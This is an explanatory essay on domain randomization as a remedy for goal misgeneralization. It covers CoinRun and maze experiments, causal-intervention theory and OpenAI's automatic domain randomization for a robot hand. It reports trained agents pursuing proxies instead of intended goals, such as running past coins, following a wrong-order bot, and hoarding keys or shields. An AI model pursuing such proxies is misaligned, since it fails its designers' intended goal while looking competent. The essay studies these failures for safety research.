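# Choosing which environment factors to randomize when proxies are unknown in advance

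## Proxy goals and domain randomization

Domain randomization trains a machine learning system on many versions of its environment instead of one. A simulator might choose a new floor colour, friction coefficient and camera angle for each run, so that the system cannot learn to depend on particular values of these factors. Roboticists developed the method to transfer what a robot learns in simulation to real hardware. It is also relevant to AI safety, because a trained system sometimes pursues something that merely accompanied its designer's goal during training. Randomization can break that correlation, but only if it varies the right factor.

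Most of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning, which is roughly training by trial and error. An *agent* acts in an environment and receives a numerical *reward*, such as ten points for picking up a coin. Its *policy*, usually a neural network, maps what the agent observes to what it does next, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward of an attempt, called the *return*. Each attempt, or *episode*, takes place in a *level*, which is one version of the environment with every wall, monster and coin in a definite spot. *Environment factors* are all the things about the environment that could differ between episodes, such as lighting, friction and object position, and a level fixes a value for each of them.

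The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the agent to do, such as reach the coin. A *proxy* is a feature or goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but may not do so later. *Goal misgeneralization* is a failure in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal.

Goal misgeneralization requires that the agent stay capable in the new environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a simulated agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot competently around every obstacle and did far worse than it would have by moving randomly. The training rewards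 had always been correct, which distinguishes this case from specification gaming, where a system exploits a badly chosen reward (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*). The behaviour arose unintentionally in an agent that DeepMind researchers had built for another purpose.

### The CoinRun experiments

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and touching any obstacle in between is fatal. Only the coin gives reward. The level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps. The game generates each level from a seed number, so the supply is practically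 endless. But in every level, an agent trying to get the coin needs to make the same moves as one trying to reach the right-hand end.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin next to the wall at the right end. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin on the way.

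A raw score can hide this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and found that the agent picked up the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which sounds like a half-decent coin collector. But a crude script that did nothing except cycle through rightward moves and jumps got the coin in 55.50%. Most of the agent's coins just happened to lie on its route, and the small remainder could easily come from its being better at avoiding monsters and pits. Armstrong and colleagues also watched it play: in one level it jumps against the right wall over and over with the coin in plain view behind it. (Two of the five authors work for a company, Aligned AI, and the paper presents a proprietary remedy, but the comparison between the ordinary agent and the script does not depend on that remedy.)

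The failure alone did not show which proxy the agent had learned. Its behaviour fit both "move right" and "go to the tall wall", since the coin had always been beside one. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. However, the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The agent's policy and critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

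Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a different share of each agent's training levels. With a share of just 2%, the agents ran past the coin far less often, and larger shares helped further. The team counted deaths and stuck agents separately, so that they didn't mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal. They also worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than that, so they may not have been entirely blind to it.

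Shah and colleagues replicated the result with a different training algorithm and a different way of adding variety. They changed how far the coin could be displaced, from a fixed spot at the end to anywhere in the level, rather than how many levels had a displaced coin. They averaged over ten training runs per setting and tested each on 1,000 episodes. When the coin was fixed in training, the agent scored nearly the same whether the coin was visible or not. When the coin was spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent collected coins anywhere, including in the left 80%, where none had appeared in training.

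A little variation can be enough because a level with the coin in the middle is a *distinguishing level*, meaning one where pursuing the proxy gives a worse result under the intended goal. An agent that runs past the coin loses reward there, so training can discourage the habit. The original training levels included no distinguishing levels, and adding more of the same kind would not have supplied one. Shah and colleagues drew their training levels from a pool of about a hundred million, and the agent with the fixed coin still learned to run right. Terrain, monsters and pits varied across that pool, but the coin's position, which could have separated the two goals, stayed the same.

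These are early results from one small game and one proxy that the experimenters knew about, so the 2% and 20% figures may not hold in other settings. In a second game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that ordinary domain randomization still produces goal misgeneralization in grid mazes when distinguishing levels are rare enough in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from the way it was trained. Its experiments cover over 100 training pipelines,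 with the agents from each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### From simulated robots to real ones

Domain randomization was first developed to help robots trained in simulation work in the real world, not to address proxies. Researchers prefer to train robots in simulation because robots learn slowly and break things, but no simulator matches the world exactly. It may get friction wrong, leave out the slack in real gears, or render unrealistic images. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap. Instead of making the simulator more accurate, domain randomization varies the simulated worlds. If they vary enough, the system may treat the real world as one more variation.

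The idea is older than deep learning. In their survey *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) trace its roots to the Monte Carlo method of 1949, which computes a result from many random samples. In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to sensors and motors during learning, and got what the survey calls arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. The demonstration most people cite is the one by Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*. They trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. (This was supervised learning from labelled pictures, not reinforcement learning.) Every training picture was synthetic and none of them looked realistic. For each one the simulator drew new values for

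- the number and shape of the distractor objects on the table,
- the position and texture of everything on the table, and the textures of the table, the floor, the background and the robot,
- the camera's position, angle and field of view,
- the number, position and character of the lights,
- the noise in the image.

The table's height stayed fixed. On real photographs, the network located objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, and a robot using it picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter.

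Because the simulator gave every object a random texture, the network could not use colour as a proxy for the target's identity. It had to use size and shape, and it could find an object lying right beside others of the same colour.

When Tobin and colleagues retrained the network without distractor objects, its average error rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm when the target stood alone on the table, but from 1.8 to 7.2 cm when other objects were present. Testing only on lone objects would have hidden the larger increase, because the test would have omitted the same factor as the training.

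The arithmetic behind this is short. Write $\theta$ for the settings of the policy, $\xi$ for the values of the environment factors, and $J(\theta, \xi)$ for the return that the policy can expect when the factors take those values. Muratore and colleagues define training with domain randomization as maximizing the average

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws the factors. If $p$ holds a factor constant, a policy that leans on that constant value loses nothing in the average. Training then gives no reason to prefer a policy that does without it. Which of the two comes out depends on what the network and the algorithm happen to find easier to learn, and "run right" is probably easier than "recognize a coin and steer towards it".

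### Listed and unlisted factors

The outcome therefore depends on what $p$ varies, which in practice someone has to specify. A *listed factor* is one that the training setup exposes and can vary. All other factors are *unlisted*. Here, domain randomization means training an agent on levels whose listed factors take random values from ranges the designer chose.

Current tools give concrete lists of factors to randomize. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulation framework for robot learning, lets users randomize friction, mass, gravity, materials, background textures and the strength and position of lights, among others. It can also widen the ranges automatically as the agent improves, but this adds no new factors to the list. *SimVLA* (2026) trains a mobile robot in simulated kitchens and gives its whole setup in a table. Objects weigh between 0.1 and 0.5 kg and can be any colour, cabinet height averages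 0.85 m with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the robot can start out facing any direction. Language models that operate software tools need a different list. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) replaces sensor noise with noisy text, faulty motors with temporary errors from a software interface, and clutter on the table with irrelevant tools.

Each of these lists contains the factors its makers thought might differ between training and use. Muratore and colleagues recommend this approach, using prior knowledge to pick a small set of essential factors, such as terrain and ground contact for a walking robot or wind gusts for a drone. They explain that nobody randomizes everything because the computation needed to estimate the average grows exponentially with the number of factors, and learning fails if the noise gets too strong.

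This advice is sensible for the reality gap, because roboticists know a good deal about where simulators go wrong. It helps much less with proxies. CoinRun, as released, always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. That was not a simulation error, so a list of the simulator's weak points would never have included the coin's position. Shah and colleagues had to modify the game before they could vary it.

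Other factors are even harder to think of. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to gather apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was nearly always useful. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it had little use for, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved properly. The factor that needed varying was episode length, which a designer would not find by looking over the objects in a scene. The same is true of the companion's reliability, which was the factor that needed varying for the sphere-visiting agent.

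The CoinRun repair was easy because the experimenters had built the proxy themselves. They had fixed the coin at the right-hand end, so they knew to vary its position, and they could make levels that did so. A designer with a real task has neither advantage. Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty is that somebody must anticipate all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment, while any training period holds countless things constant without anyone having decided on it. Their example is an assistant that learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for its user's social life, and keeps doing so once the user would rather have a video call. It is unknown how often such constants turn into proxies. Shah and colleagues concede that many of their own examples were built to fail and so are little guide to frequency, and they would like someone to estimate what share of fixed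 features cause goal misgeneralization when they change. Langosco and colleagues leave open which proxies agents are most likely to learn, which would help to show which kinds of diversity are worth adding. Until someone can answer that question, a designer has to decide what to vary without knowing which proxy the agent will learn.

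## What varying a factor can and cannot separate

In a small enough environment, simple arithmetic shows which factors are worth varying. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, walks up and turns left or right. A pill, the only source of reward, lies at the end of the left arm in half of the episodes and at the end of the right arm in the rest. The episode ends when the agent reaches the end of either arm. The floor is sand whenever the pill is on the left and grass whenever it is on the right. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) used this maze to test agents after training, but it works just as well for comparing changes to the training.

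The intended goal is to get the pill. A policy could succeed in every episode either by looking for the pill and walking to it or by ignoring the pill and turning left on sand and right on grass.

### Moving the proxy or moving the target

If the designer randomizes the lighting, both policies still succeed every time, because the lighting is unrelated to either the pill or the floor.

Now suppose the simulator picks the floor type by coin toss in a share $p$ of the episodes. The floor matches the pill's side in all the untouched episodes and in half of the others, so the policy that follows the floor succeeds with probability

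$$(1-p) + \tfrac{p}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{p}{2}.$$

The policy that follows the pill still succeeds every time. With $p$ at 2%, the floor policy fails once in a hundred episodes, and with $p$ at 100% it does no better than guessing. (Deliberately laying the wrong floor would cost the floor policy twice as much, but it backfires at high $p$. If the floor is always wrong, an agent can succeed by turning right on sand and left on grass.)

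Alternatively, the designer can leave the floor alone and choose the pill's side by coin toss in the same share of episodes. The floor then matches the pill's side as often as it does when the floor is redrawn, so the floor policy's success again falls to $1 - p/2$. But the designer needs to know much less to think of moving the pill, only that the agent should get it, and doesn't have to suspect the floor first.

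This matters when there are proxies that nobody has noticed. Suppose a poster always hangs on the pill's side of the maze. A policy that follows the poster still succeeds every time if only the floor is redrawn. Redrawing the pill's position also lowers that policy's success rate to $1 - p/2$, along with that of any policy that relies on a draught, a hum or a wall pattern too faint for a person to see. A policy that takes a majority vote among these clues does no better, because the clues still agree with one another and so fail together.

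Varying the floor is *proxy randomization*, and varying the pill's position is *target randomization*. The target is whatever the agent must reach to achieve the intended goal. Moving the coin in CoinRun was target randomization, so it worked against both the "move right" and "go to the tall wall" proxies.

Target randomization works only if the pill moves after everything else is in place. If the level generator places the pill first and then hangs the poster to match, randomizing the pill's initial position moves both and does not separate them. The reward also has to move with the pill. If the program still rewards the agent for reaching the arm where the pill originally lay, moving the pill trains the agent to ignore it.

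### Features that move with the target

Moving the pill can't separate it from its colour. If the pill is always red, the policies "go to the pill" and "go to anything red" succeed equally often wherever the pill is. Colour is then a *target-attached feature*, meaning that it moves with the target and still identifies it perfectly however often the target moves. The table gives each policy's chance of success when the simulator redraws one factor in a share $p$ of the episodes.

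| Factor redrawn | Goes to the pill | Follows the floor | Follows the poster | Goes to anything red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Floor type | 1 | 1 − p/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pill's position | 1 | 1 − p/2 | 1 − p/2 | 1 |
| Pill's colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | below 1 |

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random in each maze so that its location could not become a proxy. They then tested the agent in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things. The training levels could not distinguish between these goals because the target was always both yellow and a diagonal line.

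With target randomization, the designer no longer has to think of everything in the environment, but still has to think of the target's own colour, shape, size and sound, and vary each separately.

A feature can also change with the target without being part of it. The sphere-visiting agent had learned to follow an expert that visited the spheres in the right order. Whenever the order changed, the expert's route changed too, so varying the order could not have separated "visit the spheres in the right order" from "follow the expert".

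Things that help an agent reach its target are even harder to separate from the target. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. To separate keys from chests, the designer would have had to vary the ratio between them in training. Moving the chests around would not have helped, because every key would still have been worth collecting.

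### Targets that a designer cannot move

Some targets cannot be moved freely. An agent that has to leave a room needs a door, and doors are in walls, so varying the door's position cannot separate "go to the door" from "go to a wall". Other targets have no position to vary. Language models, for instance, often learn from a *reward model*, a second model that scores their answers. It is supposed to score answers by their quality, but no simulator has a setting for quality.

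*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a workaround that doesn't require anyone to list the proxies in advance. A language model identifies the attributes that make an answer good, then edits answers one attribute at a time, so that each pair differs in, say, accuracy and as little else as possible. Other pairs differ in wording but not in quality, and the reward model learns to score them as ties. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%. According to the paper, editing the quality attributes is mostly enough to make the reward model less sensitive to a much larger set of irrelevant features.

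This is target randomization for an abstract target, and it probably has the same weakness. If the editing model tends to write longer answers whenever it makes them more accurate, length becomes a target-attached feature. The method also depends on the language model's having the right idea of quality. (Someone or something has to judge the original answers as well, which brings in proxies of its own.)

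### Randomization as an intervention

Causal inference explains why the two methods differ. It represents variables as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the maze, the level generator is a common cause of the pill's side, the floor and the poster. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, which removes the arrows into it and keeps the arrows out of it. Redrawing the pill's position therefore removes its link to the floor and the poster but keeps the position's own effects, such as where a red patch appears in the agent's view.

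In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat domain randomization as a set of interventions and ask how many are enough. Their first theorem assumes that the environment's state consists of variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and that the reward is a linear function of some of them plus Gaussian noise. If training includes an intervention on every variable, the data are enough to identify the direct causes of the reward.

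*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) relies on the fact that a causal relationship stays the same when something else changes. Its method compares groups of data collected under different conditions and looks for sets of variables that predict the outcome in the same way in every group. For example, suppose the outcome is the side that holds the reward, and the floor matches the pill in one group of episodes but is random in another. The floor predicts the outcome perfectly in the first group and not at all in the second, so it fails the test. The pill's side passes because it predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups.

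The method then reports only the variables that all the passing sets have in common. Given nothing but matched episodes, the floor and the pill each pass on their own, the two sets share no member, and the method reports nothing. (To report the pill, it also needs a group where the pill lies on one side more often than the other. Otherwise the reward is on the left half the time in every group, and a set with no variables in it passes too.)

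A two-variable case shows what goes wrong without the right intervention. Let the reward be $R = X_1$, and let $X_2$ equal $X_1$ in every training level. Then the prediction

$$\hat{R} = w X_1 + (1-w) X_2$$

is perfect for every value of $w$. Interventions on $X_3$, $X_4$ and so on leave all these values equally good, just as new lighting left the floor policy untouched. An intervention on $X_2$ leaves only $w = 1$. So does an intervention on $X_1$, as long as $X_2$ does not follow it.

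Intervening on every variable is therefore sufficient but not always necessary, as Peters and colleagues point out. In some graphs, a single intervention reveals all the direct causes. It must target the direct cause furthest downstream, every other direct cause must feed into that one, and the coefficients must not cancel out. Other interventions are much less informative. Intervening on an effect of the outcome only rules out that effect as a cause, and intervening on a variable that is independent of everything else, like the lighting in the maze, reveals nothing about the causes.

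The requirements are stricter when the variables are observed only through something like a camera image. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) proves that even in a linear model, recovering the hidden variables and their causal graph takes one intervention per variable in the worst case. Most designers don't need to recover that much. Training an agent to follow the pill, for example, doesn't require reconstructing the maze's whole causal graph.

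When interventions are missing, the method of Peters and colleagues reports fewer causes, or none, so its user can see that the data were insufficient to identify the causes. In reinforcement learning, the user gets no such warning, because the return looks perfect for every value of $w$.

The theorem also shows only that the data contain the answer, not that a neural network trained in the ordinary way will find it. Mozifian and colleagues trained simulated robot arms with random backgrounds and table textures, and added a training objective that pushes the network to represent equivalent situations similarly even when they look different. They report that without this objective, the policies overfitted to the training scenes and failed in new ones.

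### Changes that leave the task intact

Under the second theorem in the paper by Mozifian and colleagues, an intervention is safe if it keeps the environment *bisimilar* to the original. Two situations are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to situations that are themselves bisimilar. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the example of a robot washing dishes. The robot needs to know where the dishes are and how dirty they are, so new wallpaper doesn't affect its task.

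The definition covers later situations as well as immediate reward because an agent has to plan ahead. In CartPole, a standard exercise where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to determine the reward at any moment, but predicting the return also requires their velocities. Zhang and colleagues therefore count indirect causes of the reward as relevant too. By that standard, the keys in the chest game are relevant, so even a method that correctly identified everything relevant would not stop an agent from collecting too many keys.

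Mozifian and colleagues call an intervention "valid" if it improves generalization, and their theorem is that every bisimilar change is valid. But their proof shows only that such a change leaves the causes of the reward as they were, so the agent learns nothing false from it. New lighting in the pill maze meets this condition but does nothing about the floor. They also warn in their introduction that perturbing irrelevant factors can make a policy worse in the real world. So it is safer to read "valid" as "leaves the task intact" and to decide separately whether a change is worth making.

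For the same reason, the variation need not be realistic. A floor of purple stripes breaks the link between floor and pill as well as real grass would, if the stripes appear equally often with the pill on either side. Mozifian and colleagues trained their policies in simulation with random colours and textures, then tested them on a real robot arm. Two versions with the added objective touched the target in 8 and 7 of 10 attempts, against 5 of 10 for a version without it. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the three versions, but all of them succeeded at least half the time in a real scene they had not trained on.

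Physical factors need more care. Mozifian and colleagues suggest that an extreme friction coefficient would be fine too, but their second theorem doesn't cover friction, because friction changes what happens next. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case by treating the simulator as a set of environments with different physics and assuming that the real environment is one of them. The best policy then generally needs memory, because the agent has to work out from its first few steps how slippery the floor is and adapt.

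Chen and colleagues measure how far this policy falls short of the best possible policy for the real environment. If the set is finite or varies smoothly enough, the shortfall grows no faster than roughly the square root of the episode length, whereas in the worst case it would grow in proportion to the length. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited time, which rules out irreversible mistakes. These guarantees are strong, but they assume that the real environment is in the set, and an unlisted factor can make that assumption false. If the floor matches the pill in every simulated maze, a real maze where they do not match is outside the set, so the guarantees do not apply to it.

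### Why a designer cannot randomize everything

Even with unlimited computation, a designer could vary only the factors that a simulator's builders made variable. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulator that lets users vary unusually many factors, in which a robot builds shapes out of blocks. Users can set gravity, floor friction, the colour of the floor, the size, mass and colour of the blocks, the mass and colour of the robot's links, and the shape to build. They can change these between episodes or during one, and can train on one range of values and test on another. The paper compares the simulator with seven other benchmarks, including CoinRun, none of which offers interventions of this kind.

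Even so, *CausalWorld* sets the time limit at ten seconds per block, so more blocks always come with more time. One of its observation modes includes the time left, and an agent could learn to rely on that link, much as the shield-collecting agent came to depend on short episodes. Randomizing every factor on the list would leave the link in place unless somebody also thought to change the time-limit rule.

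Other changes are possible but alter the task. Mozifian and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to reach a red goal. If the designer recolours the goal, what the agent sees no longer matches what the reward function rewards. But the agent that was supposed to reach the diagonal line and chased yellow instead needed the line to be recoloured during training. Whether recolouring helps or spoils the task depends only on what the designer intended, so a designer who wants to vary everything except what defines the task has to state what defines it. That takes one sentence when the task is to reach a pill in a maze, but it may be most of the problem when the task is to give a good answer.

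## Automatic domain randomization and its fixed parameter list

A designer who has listed some factors still has to choose a range for each. If the range for friction is too narrow, it may not include the real floor's friction, and if it is too wide, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's robotics team used to set its ranges by hand, training a policy, trying it on the robot, adjusting the ranges and starting again. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced this loop with *automatic domain randomization* (ADR), an algorithm that widens each range as the agent improves.

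The robot was a five-fingered hand, and its policy trained only in simulation. Ordinary software worked out the moves to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

### How ADR widens a range

The simulator has $d$ adjustable parameters, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, such as gravity and the size of the cube. ADR draws each $\lambda_i$ independently and uniformly between a lower bound $\phi_i^L$ and an upper bound $\phi_i^H$. At the start, both bounds equal a value the team calibrated on the physical robot, so there is only one environment. The algorithm then repeats the following loop.

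1. With probability one half, draw every parameter from its range and run an ordinary training episode.
2. Otherwise, pick one parameter at random, fix it at its lower or upper bound, and draw all the others from their ranges. Akkaya and colleagues call this boundary sampling.
3. Run the policy there and store its number of successes in a buffer that belongs to that bound.
4. Once the buffer holds 240 results, average them and empty it.
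5. If the average is 20 successes or more, move the bound outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or fewer, move it inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it alone.

An agent that performs well at the edge of a range is probably ready for a slightly wider one. Because each buffer belongs to a single bound, ADR can widen the range for gravity without changing the range for friction. The step of 0.02 is a change in $\lambda$, not in physical units. The simulator multiplies the cube's default size by $e^{0.15\lambda}$, so one step changes the size at the bound by about 0.3%.

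Starting with narrow ranges also makes learning faster. Akkaya and colleagues compared ADR with training from scratch on four fixed sets of ranges, using the simpler task of turning a plain block to a given orientation. ADR reached good performance much sooner than training on any of the fixed sets, and training took longer when the fixed ranges were wider.

### Entropy counts only the listed factors

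Akkaya and colleagues measure how much variety ADR has reached by its *entropy*. A uniform distribution over a range of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$, and ADR's entropy is the average over all the parameters:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is nats per dimension. Take two parameters with ranges 0.4 and 0.2 wide. Then

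$$\mathcal{H} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.4 + \ln 0.2) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.916 - 1.609) \approx -1.26.$$

If the first range widens to 0.5, which takes five steps, the entropy rises to $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.2) \approx -1.15$. (Negative values are normal here, because the logarithm of any width below 1 is negative.)

Suppose these two parameters are the lighting and the friction in the pill maze, where the floor always matches the pill's side. A policy that follows the floor finds the pill in every episode, both before and after the range widens. Its success causes ADR to widen the range, so the entropy goes up while the floor remains a perfect proxy.

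This doesn't show up in the formula, because an unlisted factor has no term in the sum and isn't counted in $d$. If floor type were listed but stuck at a single value, its width would be zero and the entropy would be minus infinity, which would be easy to notice.

Even listing the right factor may not be enough, because ADR stops widening a factor's range, or narrows it, when the policy does poorly at the range's bound. Suppose a designer lists the coin's distance from the end wall in CoinRun and starts it at zero. A policy that runs right does well until the coin is far enough from the wall for the policy to miss it, and the range then stops growing or shrinks. The agent might still learn to look for the coin from the levels already in the range, or the range might stay too small to teach it that, as small ranges were for the cheese-seeking agent. A range that stops widening would at least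 point to a factor that the policy can't handle.

### Manual and automatic ranges on a real hand

For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues gave each policy ten trials on the real hand. In every trial, the hand applied the same scramble to a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up. The full scramble took 43 moves, of which 26 rotated a face and 17 flipped the whole cube. The first four policies in the table got the face angles from sensors inside the cube, and the last used only cameras.

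| Policy | Training | Entropy | Mean moves completed | Trials reaching half | Trials completing all 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | 2 weeks | at most −0.569 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| ADR | 2 weeks | −0.084 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| ADR (XL) | months | 0.467 | 17.8 | 3 | 1 |
| ADR (XXL) | months | 0.479 | 26.8 | 6 | 2 |
| ADR (XXL), cameras only | months | 0.479 | 12.8 | 2 | 0 |

Only the top two rows are a fair comparison, since those policies had the same training time and computing power. ADR doubled the mean, but neither policy came close to completing half of the scramble. Other policies did, but they trained for months at a larger scale while the team also changed the simulator, the network and ADR itself, so their success can't be credited to the automatic ranges alone.

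The block task gives cleaner evidence. After almost 14 days of training each, the ADR policy averaged 13.3 successful turns in a row on the real hand, against 2.7 for the policy with manual ranges. In simulation the manual policy had been slightly ahead, with 42.5 against 40.5. But that simulated test drew its levels from the manual ranges, so it could not expose what those ranges had left out. (ADR helped less with the separate network that located the cube in camera images. On real images, its average error for the angle of the top face was 13.8°, against 15.9° with manual ranges.)

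Higher entropy went with better real-world performance in these experiments, but three members of the same team later found that this does not hold in general, which limits entropy's use as a measure of robustness. In *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020) took policies from different points in three ADR training runs for the block task and tested them on the real hand. In one run, entropy rose from −0.81 to −0.73 while the mean number of successful rotations fell from 3.15 to 2.55. In another, entropy rose from minus infinity to −0.51 and the mean barely changed, from 3.75 to 3.70. The drop in the first run could easily be chance (p = 0.43), but the mean did not rise with entropy in either run.

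Another proposed measure uses recordings from the real robot. A second network trains in the same simulated environments as the policy and learns to predict what happens next. The better it predicts the real recordings, the better the policy should transfer. This measure tracked performance on the real robot more closely than entropy did. It would probably do little to reveal a proxy, though, because a network can predict how a cube will move without any information about which goal the policy is pursuing.

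### The factors that people chose

ADR sets the ranges, but Akkaya and colleagues had to supply the list. It included

- physics that the simulator already modelled, such as friction, gravity, masses, the cube's size and the stiffness of the hand's tendons,
- physical effects that the team programmed itself, such as slack in the motors and a delay between command and movement,
- noise in the policy's observations,
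- lights, camera positions, colours, materials and image distortions, for the vision network.

The parameter list for the Rubik's cube was longer than the one for the block. People had added, for example, separate friction parameters for the hand and the cube, and noise in the hand's actions. ADR could then widen the range for gravity to 6 to 14 m/s², but it could not have added gravity to the list.

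The trained hand nevertheless coped with some changes that were not on the parameter list. The team put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several flips and rotations each time, but the team did not measure how much its performance dropped.

One reason may be that the policy had memory and used it to adapt. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which averaged about 4 seconds. When the researchers randomized the physics again partway through a trial, flips slowed down and then sped up again. The memory also held information about the environment, which a small network could use to predict with over 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

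This kind of adaptation makes an agent more capable without necessarily changing what it pursues. If an agent in CoinRun learned to adjust to slippery ground, it would reach the right-hand wall more reliably and probably run past the coin just as often. Training on wider ranges of physics parameters could therefore make an agent better at pursuing a wrong goal.

### Random forces for unmodelled effects

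Akkaya and colleagues recognized that ADR cannot randomize an effect that the simulator doesn't model. Their partial answer was to disturb the hand in ways that nobody had specified. At the start of each episode, the simulator creates a neural network with random weights and keeps it for the whole episode. This network receives the positions of the fingertips and the state of the cube, and outputs an action of its own. The simulated hand then carries out a blend of the two actions,

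$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{random}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the policy has full control, and at $\alpha = 1$ it has none. The simulator also applies random forces and twists of strength $\beta$ to the cube. ADR adjusts the ranges of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as it does those of its other parameters.

Because the disturbance depends on the state of the hand and the cube, it can imitate more complicated effects than plain noise can. For instance, a finger might drag only when it is bent, even if no one had thought of that fault. Akkaya and colleagues also trained the network to act as an opponent, but random networks gave better transfer between simulators. They think this is because random networks provide more variety, even though a trained opponent is stronger.

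*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) replaces the usual parameters with a neural network that disturbs the torques at a walking robot's joints and gets new random weights every episode. The paper argues that changing a list of physical parameters can produce only a restricted class of disturbances, while a neural network can produce many more, and reports that its experiments support this.

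These methods cover unlisted factors, but only those whose effects resemble a push on the object or a fault in the motors. Disturbing the character's movements in CoinRun would leave the coin beside the wall, and disturbing an agent's steps in the pill maze would leave the floor matching the pill. Such disturbances would also not change the length of an episode or the colour of a target.

The designer still has to decide what the random network disturbs. For the agent that learned to follow an expert bot around the coloured spheres, disturbing the agent's own movements would not have made the expert less reliable, so following it would have remained a good strategy. But if the network had disturbed the expert's movements, the expert would sometimes have visited the wrong sphere, and following it would have reduced the agent's reward. The designer would have needed to recognize that the expert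 might go wrong, but would not have needed to specify how.

### Choosing where to sample

ADR draws uniformly within each range, which may waste time on levels the agent has already mastered. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, keep the ranges fixed and learn where in them to sample. (They also abbreviate their method to ADR, although it is a different algorithm.)

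In their method, a sampler proposes parameter values, and the agent acts both in the resulting environment and in a standard reference environment. Another network, the discriminator, predicts which of the two environments an episode came from. The sampler earns a reward when the discriminator is correct, so it learns to propose environments where the agent behaves differently than in the reference environment. As the agent learns to handle these environments, the difference shrinks, and the sampler earns less reward for them and proposes others.

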